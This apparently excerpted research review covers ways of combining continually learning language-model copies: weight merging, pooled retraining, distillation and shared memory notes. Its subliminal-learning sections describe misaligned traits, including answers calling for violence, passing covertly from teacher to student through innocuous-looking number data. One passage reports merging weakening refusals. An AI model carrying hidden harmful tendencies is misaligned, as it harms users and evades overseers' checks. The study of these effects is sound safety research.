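|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.2% | 67.2% | 66.7% | 60.1% |
| Least predictable actions | 77.3% | 69.1% | 68.8% | 61.9% |
| Best match to the examples | 81.4% | 73.2% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

The untrained model completed 67.2% of the first set of tasks, so training on random records from the second pool did not help on average, even though every action in them had succeeded. The 40 examples covered the same two kinds of chore as the tests, which gave the winning rule an advantage. An accounting firm would have to supply examples of the work it wanted its copy to do well. Yan and colleagues did not test repeated rounds of learning or whether the copies kept their other abilities.

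None of these language-model experiments compares a restarted fork with one that has kept learning for months. At the accounting firm's rate of about 500,000 tokens per working day, Yan and colleagues' copies each trained on about one day of material, Shenfeld and colleagues' model on about two days of disaster questions, and Lin and colleagues' model on at most eight days of trivia. The plasticity experiments on language models lasted far longer but used much smaller models and did not measure forgetting. Until longer tests exist, the firm could keep using its old fork while the developer trains a replacement, try both on recent work and on a fixed set of older tasks, and switch only if the replacement does better.

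## Experiments on merging the weights of separately trained copies

Once several forks have each learned something useful, the developer can try to merge them into one model. The best merging methods keep most of what the forks learned when there are only a handful of them, each trained on a different benchmark task. These methods lose more as the number of forks grows, and simpler methods can ruin skills that take many steps.

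### What the comparisons measure

In the usual experiment, researchers copy one pretrained model, fine-tune each copy on a different task, merge the copies and test the merged model on every task. They call the fine-tuned copies specialists or experts.

Suppose the pretrained model catches 40% of doubled invoices, the accounting firm's fork catches 90%, and a merged model catches 65%. The merged model beats the pretrained one, so the merge has passed on part of the lesson. It has kept half of what the fork learned:

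(65 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 50%

The firm would still lose 25 percentage points by giving up its fork. To find out why, the developer needs to train another model on all the firms' data together. If that model catches 85%, then 5 of the lost points come from using one set of weights for every firm, and the other 20 come from the merging. Without this comparison, the developer can't easily tell whether a better merging method would help.

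Researchers also test the merged model on tasks that none of the specialists trained for, to see whether it has kept the pretrained model's general abilities. When researchers merge forks one after another, they track backward transfer, which is the change in accuracy on each earlier task between the merge that added it and the final merge, averaged across those tasks. A negative figure means forgetting. A figure near zero can mean that the model retained the earlier tasks, but it can also mean that the model never learned them.

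### From a single average to a repeated cycle

Model soups, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, average the weights of copies trained on the same task with different settings. The averaged models were more accurate and robust. Later that year, task arithmetic combined copies trained on different tasks by adding up the changes to their weights. In 2023, TIES-Merging removed the smallest changes and settled conflicts among the rest by a vote. According to *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024), most earlier studies used models with fewer than 7 billion parameters and merged only two or three specialists. Developers had nevertheless begun using merging to build large models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

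*ColD Fusion* (Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues, 2022) describes the early experiment closest to a fleet of learning copies. A server sends the current model to several contributors, and each fine-tunes it on a private dataset and returns the weights. The server then averages the weights and sends out the average to start the next round. This is close to federated averaging, but each contributor finishes its training before sending anything back, and the contributors can have entirely different tasks.

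The main test used RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, and 35 datasets of text classification and similar tasks. In each of 30 rounds, eight randomly chosen datasets represented the contributors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then fine-tuned the final merged model separately on every dataset and compared the results with fine-tuning from the original RoBERTa. Starting from the merged model improved results by 2.33 percentage points on average. Joint training on all the datasets gained 1.62 points and a single round of merging gained 0.92, so repeating the cycle seems to have helped a lot. The merged model was a better starting point than the original on 75% of the datasets, and its worst loss was 1.73 points.

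The gain was larger when training data was scarce. With 100 examples of each new task, the merged model beat the original by 6.73 points after 20 rounds. A new customer's copy might therefore learn faster if it started from a merge of other customers' copies.

As a stricter test of whether the merged network had retained what it learned, and not just become a better starting point for further training, Don-Yehiya and colleagues froze it and trained only a small final layer for each task. It did better than the jointly trained model and came fairly close to separate fine-tuning. But with eight datasets per round for 30 rounds, each dataset took part about seven times, so contributors repeatedly trained on the same data. That repetition may not happen in practice. An accounting firm, for example, would stop supplying examples of a client's invoices after the client left.

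### Merging forks as they arrive

Most merging methods need all the forks at once, so the developer would have to store every fork and repeat the whole merge whenever a new one arrived. In continual merging, the developer combines each new fork with the current merged model and then discards the fork. Several methods from 2026 do this without any of the firms' data.

Qiu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Merge*, try to protect the pretrained model's general knowledge as well as the earlier forks' lessons. Their method relies on the fact that a weight matrix responds strongly to some directions of input and hardly at all to others. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds these directions and ranks them. For a new task vector τ, SAFE-Merge works through each layer as follows:

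1. It finds the 128 directions to which the pretrained weights respond most strongly, and treats them as a stand-in for general knowledge. It also finds the strongest directions of τ that don't overlap with these.
2. It gives every entry of τ a risk score, R = (τQ₀Q₀ᵀ)² − (τQ₁Q₁ᵀ)², where the squares apply to each entry separately. Q₀ contains the general directions and Q₁ the new task's own. A high score means that the change would mostly affect general knowledge.
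3. It keeps the entries with the lowest scores, often 30% to 50% of them, and sets the rest to zero.
4. It calculates a small correction BA, in the form of a low-rank adapter, to restore what the new task lost in step 3 while avoiding directions that earlier forks use. The correction can change only the entries that step 3 kept.
5. It adds M ⊙ (τ + BA) to the merged model, where M is 1 for the entries it kept and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

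Using the pretrained weights to guess what counts as general knowledge requires a strong assumption, which Qiu, Liao and colleagues tested. The merged model did nearly as well as the pretrained one on three general image collections when they kept the low-risk half of each task vector, but its scores dropped sharply when they kept the high-risk half.

The main tests used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and up to 20 specialists in subjects such as cars, flowers and traffic signs. On the smallest version of CLIP, the pretrained model averaged 55.6% over the 20 tasks and the specialists averaged 89.8%. Adding all the task vectors at full strength gave 34.2%, which is worse than the pretrained model with no further training. SAFE-Merge reached 73.5%. It also scored 54.9% on the general images, compared with 58.8% for the pretrained model and 44.4% for the average specialist.

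In the language test, five specialists based on the small model Flan-T5 averaged 86.0%, the merged model 84.1% and the pretrained model 76.2%. On three other language tasks, the merged model averaged 75.3%, compared with 75.0% for the pretrained model, but did slightly worse on one of them. The test used only one arrival order.

*Robust and Efficient Continual Model Merging via Global Singular Subspace Separation* (Shin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which arises after several merges. By then the developer has one combined set of changes and no record of which fork each part came from. Most methods treat this set as a single task when the next fork arrives, so the new firm's changes count as much as all the earlier firms' changes together. Each merge also distorts the oldest changes a little more.

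The method, GS3R, stores two small matrices per layer and uses them to undo the distortion from the previous merge. It then sorts the recovered directions by fork. It can do this without labels because directions from the same fork are at right angles to each other, while those from different forks often aren't. Each fork, old or new, gets an equal number of directions in the next merge. In the test with 20 tasks, a version that neither undid the distortion nor sorted the directions scored 55.6%, no better than the pretrained model. Undoing the distortion raised the score to 61.7%, and sorting the directions as well raised it to 72.7%.

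Shin and colleagues also merged four specialists based on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In one version of GS3R, the merged model averaged 69.5%, against 80.0% for the specialists and 39.4% for the original. The losses varied widely across tasks. On naming what a photograph shows, the merged model scored 93.8%, close to the specialist's 96.0%. On describing photographs taken by blind people, the specialist had improved from 41.0 to 64.8, but the merged model scored only 47.0. In a third task, the merged model often gave the right answer with extra words, so it scored 56.2% under the strict scoring rule and 69.3% under a more tolerant one.

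The method from Qiu, Wu and Tan, MADE-IT, adds experts instead of keeping one set of weights. To decide whether a new fork needs its own, it measures the overlap between two experts in each part of the network as

A = (‖U′ᵀU‖² + ‖V′ᵀV‖²) / 2r

where U and V contain the r strongest output and input directions of an existing expert, and U′ and V′ contain those of the new fork. A is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are all at right angles. The new fork joins the most similar expert if A is more than one standard deviation above the average so far. Otherwise it gets an expert of its own. The early layers needed few experts, while the later layers needed many more.

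To answer a request, the model picks the experts whose input directions best match the input. This needs no labels or training, but the model has to run the input through the pretrained network first. The number of experts also grows with the variety of the forks.

All three studies used the same public CLIP specialists and averaged their results over ten random arrival orders. The table shows the share of the specialists' gains that each merged model kept, calculated as in the invoice example.

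| Method | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 46% | 30% | 13% |
| GS3R | 82% | 67% | 50% |
| SAFE-Merge | 83% | 69% | 52% |
| MADE-IT | 92% | 85% | 75% |

The newer methods are far better than task arithmetic, but those that produce a single set of weights lose about half of the gains with 20 tasks. The decline may be partly due to the particular tasks that the longer sequences add. MADE-IT's advantage suggests that much of the loss comes from fitting every task into the same weights, and that a developer can avoid some of it by storing and running a more complicated model.

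### Agents that work over many steps

An agent's mistake can affect its later steps because its actions determine what it sees next, whereas misclassifying one photograph doesn't affect how the next is classified. If merging made an agent choose wrongly at an average of one step in 20, and any wrong choice made the task fail, the agent would complete only about 60% of ten-step tasks.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *BACAM*, merged agents that had learned to shop on a simulated website, use software tools, search for answers and do household chores in the text game ALFWorld. BACAM gives each weight a gate g between 0 and 1:

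θ(g) = θ_old + g ⊙ (θ_new − θ_old)

A gate of 0 keeps the weight from the current merged model, and a gate of 1 takes it from the new specialist. All gates start at 0, and the method then repeats these steps:

1. The candidate model, with weights θ(g), attempts 20 examples of the new task and of each earlier one.
2. On the new task, BACAM compares the candidate's probabilities for each next word with the specialist's. On the earlier tasks, it compares them with those of the previous merged model. It gives extra weight to words that trigger actions, such as search queries, so that long stretches of reasoning don't drown them out.
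3. It adjusts the gates to bring the candidate closer to the specialist, and pushes back if the candidate's behaviour on an earlier task has drifted beyond a fixed limit.
4. Where a change that helps the new task would harm an old one, it lets the gates in that part of the network open only slowly.

After the last round, the developer saves the resulting weights and discards the gates and the specialist. The table shows the success rates with Qwen2.5-7B after all four merges. The column for other methods shows the best score that any of them achieved on each task.

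| Task | Original model | Specialist | Best of the other methods | BACAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0% | 78.0% | 39.4% | 77.2% |
| Tool use | 7.0% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 38.0% |
| Search | 12.5% | 24.3% | 25.1% | 23.8% |
| Chores, familiar settings | 20.7% | 98.6% | 72.1% | 88.6% |
| Chores, new settings | 15.7% | 91.0% | 70.2% | 86.6% |

Task arithmetic, TIES-Merging and more than ten other methods all left the model worse at using tools than it had been before any specialist training. With Llama-3.1-8B, task arithmetic lowered the average score from 12.4% to 6.9%, while BACAM raised it to 49.5%, although the BACAM-merged model scored ten points below the specialist on tool use. When Li and colleagues varied the arrival order with Qwen, the final average ranged from 56.0% to 62.8%, and the shopping score varied by 20 points.

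This comparison favours BACAM, because most of the other methods used only the weights. BACAM also needed sample tasks and working versions of all four environments, though no correct answers. With a single attempt per task instead of 20, its average fell from 62.8% to 44.0%. The method is nearly a form of training, since the merged model learns from its own attempts with a specialist as teacher. The main comparison also doesn't include a model trained on all four tasks together, so it doesn't show how much performance BACAM loses by merging.

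With many firms, the number of attempts would become a serious burden, because every new merge has to repeat all the earlier tasks. Adding 1,000 forks one at a time would take about 10 million attempts, even with only one round per merge. The developer would also need a safe test copy of each firm's software. It might do better to merge forks in groups, or to test only a sample of the old tasks each time and accept some risk of not noticing that the model has got worse at one of the others.

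### Larger models and more forks

Yadav and colleagues ran 384 merges using versions of PaLM-2, a Google language model, with 1 to 64 billion parameters. They fully fine-tuned a specialist for each of eight kinds of task, such as summarising and answering questions, then merged two, four, six or eight specialists at a time. Larger models lost less performance when merged, and more of them could be combined. Merging also worked better when the specialists started from a model that had already been trained to follow instructions. The four merging methods, which included plain averaging and TIES-Merging, gave very similar results at the larger sizes.

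The most encouraging result is that merges of eight large specialists that started from the instruction-following model often did better than a model trained on all eight tasks together when tested on tasks that no specialist had trained for. A merged model could therefore be useful to new customers even if it served each contributor less well than that firm's own fork.

Merging also worked better with larger models in the CLIP tests. With 20 tasks, GS3R kept 50% of the specialists' gains in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, while MADE-IT kept 75% and 86%.

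*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) measures the error in predicting text after merging specialists from nine subjects. With all nine merged, the average error was 0.739 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.430 in one with 32 billion. Larger models predict text better even without merging, so this difference doesn't prove that they merge better. But they also needed fewer specialists to get close to their lowest achievable error, which is stronger evidence. Five specialists were enough for 85% of the possible improvement, and six for 90%.

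A developer with 1,000 forks may still need to merge more than six, because an average over broad subjects can level off while the merged model still lacks a skill that only one firm has taught its copy. The limited number of directions in a layer is also a problem. GS3R's compact version has 256 directions per layer to divide among the forks, which gives 12 each to 20 forks but would leave most of 1,000 forks with none.

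### Forks that have trained for longer

A fork moves further from the pretrained state as it trains. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) tested how this affects merging. They trained specialist adapters for Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, instruction following, several languages and safety. For each specialist, they found how much training gave the best results on fresh examples, and saved versions trained for between a quarter and five times that long.

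Plain averaging worked best with specialists that had trained for less time than was ideal for their individual performance. At five times the ideal, the merged model's average accuracy had fallen by 14 to 23 percentage points. TIES-Merging worked best with specialists that had trained for longer than the ideal, and gained 2.5 to 8.7 points over merging them at their individual best. Kozodoi and colleagues explain that longer training strengthens useful changes but also adds noise, much of which TIES-Merging removes by deleting small and conflicting changes. The loss barrier between pairs of specialists kept rising with training but stayed below 0.35, so the specialists seem to have remained in a connected region.

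The effect on safety training was less consistent. In the largest model, plain averaging led to refusals of 25.5% of harmful requests when the specialists were at their best, and 6% after five times as much training. With TIES-Merging, refusals rose from 53.5% to 68.5% after three times as much training. But in the 2-billion-parameter model, they fell from 36% to 16.5%. A developer could therefore improve the merged model's accuracy and weaken its refusals at the same time.

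Earlier tests were less favourable. According to Kozodoi and colleagues, Horoi and colleagues (2025) found that training specialists for too long made merging worse with every method, including TIES-Merging. The specialists had memorised difficult examples, and merging discarded what they had memorised. Horoi and colleagues used smaller models and smaller adapters, which may explain the difference. If merging loses difficult examples first, a merged model might still catch obvious cases of doubled invoices but miss those where the supplier's name has also changed.

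In these experiments, longer training meant continuing with the same 10,000 examples. A deployed copy that keeps learning sees new examples, so it should memorise less, but its weights may change in ways not seen in models fine-tuned on benchmarks.

### Copies that don't share a start

All the language-model specialists in these tests inherited their arrangement of units from a common pretrained model. Robots may not have that advantage if their owners train each robot's control network from scratch. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) studies how to combine the trained weights of robots that have each learned from their own data. Sending only the weights takes far less communication than sending the recordings. The stated aim is for the whole fleet to learn when one robot does.

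The networks of two such robots could do the same job with their units in different orders, and averaging their weights would then destroy the skill. The paper's method, FLEET-MERGE, therefore has to account for these symmetries before combining the networks. A developer that can choose would find it simpler to start every robot from the same pretrained network. Like agent work, robot control is a demanding test because a small error in one movement changes the situation in which the robot makes the next.

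### How real forks would differ

In the continual merging tests, every specialist started from the original pretrained state and was merged only once. A developer would probably instead send the merged model back to the firms, let their copies continue learning from there, and merge again. ColD Fusion repeated that cycle successfully with a small model. But Wang and Deng (2026), in *Revitalizing the Beginning*, found that further training from merged weights can make little progress at first. They studied successive versions of a single image model, so their result may not apply to many copies that restart from the same merged model after each round.

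The training was also brief. If Kozodoi and colleagues' examples averaged 500 tokens, each specialist learned from about 5 million tokens, the equivalent of two weeks of the accounting firm's records. Most of the tests had clean labels, whereas an accountant might wrongly mark a genuine second delivery as a duplicate. Deleting small weight changes would not necessarily remove that error, because a repeated mistake can change the weights as much as a correct rule does.

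Real forks might be easier to merge than benchmark specialists in one respect. The specialists usually have unrelated tasks, while many of the 1,000 firms would teach their copies much the same skills, and similar changes reinforce each other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested something like this by giving five contributors different examples from one dataset, with new examples in every round, and the merged model kept improving. Tests with unrelated tasks may therefore exaggerate how much the merged model loses of the skills its copies share.

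These experiments provide less evidence about rare skills, which are the main reason to collect lessons from many firms, and almost no evidence about contradictory house rules. In a more realistic test, researchers would put perhaps 50 copies to work in different firms for six months and merge them every month. They would score common skills, rare skills and house rules separately, and compare the merged model with one trained on the records of all the firms that agreed to share them.

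## Experiments on passing on learning through data, distillation and notes

Merging starts from finished weights, along with every conflict between them. Instead of merging the forks' weights, a developer can pass on records of the copies' work, a fork's answers, or notes that an instance writes.

### Training the next model on everyone's records

In pooled retraining, the developer collects session records from many instances and trains the next model on them. The blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* imagines Anthropic doing this every month with successful Claude Code sessions. The post suggests this might produce very powerful coding agents but doesn't count it as continual learning. The copies in use stay frozen between releases, so the accounting firm might wait a month to benefit from its own corrections. But a single training run can use all the firms' records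 at every step, so nothing is lost through merging and only real conflicts between firms remain.

In an online discussion, one participant argued that human knowledge grew over millennia because each generation taught the next, and that AI could do the same. In the participant's example, a million instances of a hypothetical Claude Opus 9 each gather a week of experience, and Anthropic uses it to pretrain Opus 10 a month later. The computation would be affordable. If each instance recorded as much as the accounting firm does, about 500,000 tokens per working day, they would produce 2.5 trillion tokens in a five-day week. Training on them once would cost about $900,000 at the rates used earlier for DeepSeek V3.

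Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that gathering experience and training on it isn't enough. He expected a model trained on its own output to become less varied without becoming smarter. The developer could instead let the model think for a while and train it only on its conclusions. Byrnes thought this might work a little, but the model would eventually make mistakes, absorb them through training, and make more mistakes as a result.

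The mathematics supports part of this. Let p(y) be the model's probability of writing answer y. If the model writes a great many answers and trains on all of them, its average loss is

−Σ p(y) log q(y)

where q(y) is the probability after training. This is lowest when q equals p, so the model has nothing to learn from its own unselected answers. Developers can also sample at a temperature T below 1, which favours likely words by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If the model learns the new probabilities exactly and repeats the process k times, the power becomes 1/Tᵏ. With T = 0.8, a word with a 60% chance against a single alternative rises to 78% after five rounds, though nothing has shown that it was the better choice.

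Experience helps when it brings in information from outside the model, such as an accountant's verdict. Suppose a copy is right about a share a of suspicious invoices, and the accountants approve right answers with probability c and wrong ones with probability f. If the developer keeps only the approved answers, the share of them that is right is

ac / (ac + (1 − a)f)

If 40% of the model's answers are right, and 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones are approved, then 75% of the approved answers are right, so training on them should improve the model. But if confident mistakes look more convincing than right answers, so that 50% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones are approved, only 36% of the approved answers are right, and another round would lower that share again.

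The participant who proposed the Opus 10 scheme had this kind of selection in mind. Agents would run experiments and consult people, and the developer would train on the polished results, much as students learn from textbooks rather than other people's laboratory notebooks. So the dispute depends largely on how well anyone can check the work. The 96 robots described earlier learn from successful runs, and people can fairly easily tell whether a robot has done its job. Byrnes is mainly concerned with open-ended research, where people have to create new ideas before there is a reliable way to test them. He points out that mathematicians developed their subject without computer programs to check their proofs.

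### Learning from a fork's answers

If a firm won't release its records, the developer may still be able to distil its fork. For each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. In a common form of distillation, the student's loss at that position is

Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) is the fork's probability for token w and q(w) is the student's. The loss is zero when the two agree. If the fork gives a 70% chance that an invoice is a duplicate and a 30% chance that it belongs to a second delivery, the student learns both figures. The developer can also train the student on text that the fork writes, but the student then learns how confident the fork is only if the fork answers the same kind of question many times.

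The fork and the student can differ in size and design because distillation compares their answers, not their weights. The developer also chooses the questions, so it can leave out the builder. But distillation doesn't settle contradictions between house rules, so the student still needs to be told which firm it is working for.

PAILab, a research group at the University of Pisa, studied a harder version of the problem in 2022. Trained models arrive one after another without their data, and a single student has to learn from all of them. PAILab's method does the following for each new model:

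1. It collects unrelated data, or generates artificial inputs by working backwards from the trained model.
2. It adds these inputs to a store of fixed size, which also holds inputs from earlier rounds.
3. It trains the student on the store with two teachers: the new model, for the new knowledge, and the student's own previous version, for the old.

Artificial inputs worked well when all the models were available at once but failed badly when the models arrived one at a time. PAILab described its method as a good baseline that was "still very far from the optimal performance". A language model has an advantage because it can write plausible practice questions, so the accounting fork could invent ledgers with doubled invoices. But it might leave out the rare cases that made its experience valuable, and the developer couldn't easily notice the omission without the firm's records.

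### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Choosing harmless questions doesn't guarantee that the student learns only harmless things. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher based on GPT-4.1 a strong preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed any references to animals and trained a student on the numbers. The student chose the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, compared with 12% without this training, according to Hughes (2026) in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, a report for the news site Live Science.

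Harmful tendencies could pass the same way. Cloud and colleagues had a teacher model with such tendencies write numbers, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. According to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026), student models trained on the remaining numbers still gave answers that called for violence or crime. By analogy, a developer who distils a fork's skill with invoices might also pass on a bad habit the fork had picked up from careless staff.

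Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, repeated the animal experiment with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each animal, they collected 30,000 replies containing only lists of whole numbers below 1,000. After training on numbers from a teacher instructed to prefer a certain animal, Llama named that animal almost every time.

Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether meaningful associations between animals and numbers explain the effect. For example, a teacher that loves cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If such associations were responsible, random noise in the weights should obscure them and weaken the effect. But when they added noise to a model and made both teacher and student from the noisy version, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests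 that much of the effect comes from accidental links between animals and numbers that both copies share.

### Why a common start carries good and bad lessons

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that both start with weights θ₀. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step towards its trait, and let τ be the resulting change in its weights. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that shows how the model's outputs on the number lists respond to each weight. On those lists, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jτ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change in proportion to

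JᵀJτ

Multiplying this by τ shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

τᵀJᵀJτ = ‖Jτ‖² ≥ 0

The product can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the trait. The student moves towards the trait whenever the teacher's change affects the number lists at all, whatever the lists are about. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) makes a similar argument for a single step and also requires the teacher and student to have identical derivatives, which they do because they start from identical weights. With different starting weights, the student would have a different J, and the product could be negative.

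For example, suppose a developer distills a fork in which two weights, x and y, have changed from 0 to 1. The change in x makes the fork spot doubled invoices, and the change in y makes it approve any bill under $100 without checking. The developer's practice ledgers contain only larger bills, so the habit never shows, but y still slightly affects the fork's output, which is x + 0.2y, or 1.2. A student that starts at (0, 0) matches this output by moving to about (1.15, 0.23), so it learns the skill and nearly a quarter of the habit. In a different model, y might affect the output in the opposite direction, as x − 0.2y. The same training would then move the student to about (1.15, −0.23), away from the habit.

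Two copies of one pretrained model share both useful and accidental connections. The fork's answers therefore carry a lot of information about how to change the student's weights, but training on them gives no way to separate the changes that improved the fork from those that harmed it.

The theorem covers only steps small enough for outputs to change almost linearly. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that it guarantees nothing about later steps. From experiments with networks that read handwritten digits, the paper attributes the effect over many steps to an alignment between student and teacher that persists during training. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) argues that a teacher's signal first becomes clearer as the teacher moves away from the common starting point, but that the student can eventually recover a smaller fraction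 of the teacher's changes. A fork with a year of training might therefore pass on its skills and bad habits less completely than a newer one.

### Students from a different model

Later experiments contradict Hadley and Gultepe's argument that subliminal learning requires a shared start, so distilling a fork into a student with a different pretrained state may not be safer. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models, mainly 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia. They trained students on number lists under many settings and counted how many developed a stronger preference for the teacher's favourite animal than any control student had. In the table, "random start" means the weights before pretraining, and the last column covers only the students that beat every control.

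| Teacher and student | Share that beat every control | Median gain in probability of the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random start, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random start, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different random start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
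| Pythia and OLMo, a different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

Forks of one pretrained model are in the top row, where transfer is by far the strongest. Transfer also occurred between different models but was usually small, and the largest cases in Pythia often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability. In the OLMo models, transfer was again strongest between copies of the same pretrained model, but starting from the same random weights gave no advantage by itself.

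Making the student a different model from the teacher protects less against passing on preferences when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text and then match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage in the main comparison. This is partly because the teacher assigns probabilities to animal names even when the text doesn't mention animals. In one test, removing 43 such tokens from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it in same-model pairs.

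Researchers disagree about which training methods are vulnerable. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the effect in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters when training used low-rank adapters and an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. The effect did not appear when training changed all the weights, or when it used plain gradient steps. But Tang and colleagues produced it in their smallest Pythia model by changing all the weights with plain gradient steps, after greatly raising the learning rate. Training all the weights may therefore reduce the risk in some cases, but developers can't rely on it.

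The developer also cannot rely on searching the data for suspicious numbers. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) report preliminary results from training models on random numbers without a teacher. Leaving selected numbers out of the loss calculation was enough to change a model's favourite animal. The numbers that worked best varied between models, even those trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's. In its tests with 30 colours, a teacher's preference for one colour could raise the student's preference for another.

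Testing the fork before distillation helps only partly. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, teachers with similar preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' training documents had expressed the preference. If several forks teach the same skill, the developer can compare them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method by Narang and colleagues that uses agreement between datasets to keep a student from expressing a trait that only a minority of them carry, but it doesn't prevent the student from learning the trait from any one dataset. Relying on agreement could also suppress a rare skill that only one firm's fork had learned.

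### One memory store for many copies

An instance can also use another's notes without training. *Learning on the Job*, a July 2026 study by Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, tested whether notes written by one model help another. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system used in the tests.

The agents handled 97 customer-service tasks for a simulated bank. Another language model played the customer, and the agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. An attempt succeeded if the bank's database ended up in exactly the right state. Each agent attempted every task four times, and the main measure, pass^1, is the share of all attempts that succeeded.

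While the store was growing, an agent that failed a task then received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule stating when a situation calls for a certain action. In accounting, a rule might be to hold the payment when a bill matches an earlier one in supplier, amount and date but has a slightly different bill number. Agents were instructed to leave out names and account numbers. If two similar situations required different actions, the agent could put both into one note with the condition for each. Notes can therefore keep two firms' licence rules side by side, whereas merging could cancel them out.

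Tablan and colleagues then froze each store and let the other model read it. The table gives pass^1 with 95% intervals.

| Model | No notes | Its own notes, while growing | The other model's finished notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.064 (0.031–0.108) | 0.170 (0.116–0.229) | 0.289 (0.222–0.358) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.248 (0.179–0.323) | 0.397 (0.320–0.474) | 0.314 (0.240–0.394) |

Tablan and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing a new set of 97 tasks at random from the originals, keeping all four attempts at each task together. The intervals for Sonnet overlap, but comparing results on the same tasks is more precise. In that comparison, Mistral's notes raised Sonnet's score by 0.066 (interval 0.018 to 0.119), and Sonnet's notes raised Mistral's by 0.224 (interval 0.160 to 0.289). Each condition ran only once, so the intervals don't show how much the results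 would vary if the models built their stores again.

The table's comparison between a model's own notes and another model's is unequal. A model using its own notes made its first attempts before it had written any lessons about those tasks, while the other model's store was complete from the start. Mistral's higher score with Sonnet's notes is therefore weak evidence that it learns better from them than from its own. By its fourth attempt with its own notes, Mistral solved 23 of the 97 tasks (24%), much closer to the 29% it achieved with Sonnet's. Sonnet solved 48 tasks (49%) on its fourth attempt with its own notes, so it probably did much better with them than with Mistral's.

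Sonnet's store helped more mainly because it covered more. It contained lessons from 49 tasks that Sonnet had solved at least once and Mistral never solved without notes. Mistral's store had lessons from only seven tasks that Mistral had solved at least once and Sonnet never solved without notes. Given the other model's notes, each model succeeded in a little under a third of its attempts at these tasks, though seven tasks are too few for a reliable comparison.

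The readers faced the same tasks that had produced the notes, and for failed tasks the notes contained the right actions. Tablan and colleagues argue that the readers weren't merely copying, because the simulated customer behaved differently each time and the notes also helped a different model. The second point is weak evidence, since a different model could also use a stored answer. Sharing notes across different tasks helped very little. In the first round, agents on later tasks could read lessons from earlier ones, but Mistral solved only nine tasks, compared with six without notes, and Sonnet solved only 26, compared with 22. Tablan and colleagues suggest that the bank's tasks have too little in common for lessons to carry over.

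This is encouraging for the accounting example, but incomplete. All 1,000 firms encounter doubled invoices, so a note about them would often apply. But if each firm added ten notes per working day to a common store, the store would grow by 2.5 million notes a year, and a copy would have to find the right one to benefit from it. Feedback in the bank tests was also always correct, while real accountants sometimes make mistakes. Earlier work cited in the study found that notes from one model can lower another's performance, because they record the first model's habits along with facts about the task.

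### Whether notes can replace training

Patel thinks that even the best notes would not be enough to pass on some skills. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he extends his saxophone comparison to an endless line of pupils who leave notes for one another, and argues that none would play well on the first try. He expects the same of many skills that AI will need at work. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle.

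In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes makes a related argument about new ideas. He says that a model interpreting its context can only choose among hypotheses it can already represent, and that a longer context doesn't help when the truth lies far outside them. If repeated retraining did overcome this, he argues, it would be because of the training algorithm and not anything the model had learned by imitating people. This distinction may not matter much to a developer that only wants AI that is better at accounting, but it matters more if notes are meant to replace retraining.

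*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online forum essay, takes the opposite side and proposes that after each task the model should write short memories, which stay in its context, and detailed documentation, which it can open when needed. Suppose the context holds a million tokens and a task takes up half of it. If the model does ten tasks a day and keeps 1,000 tokens of memories from each, it has room for 50 days of memories. By then the developer may have released a better model that can shorten the old notes. The essay accepts that notes don't make the model more intelligent, but expects regular releases to do that.

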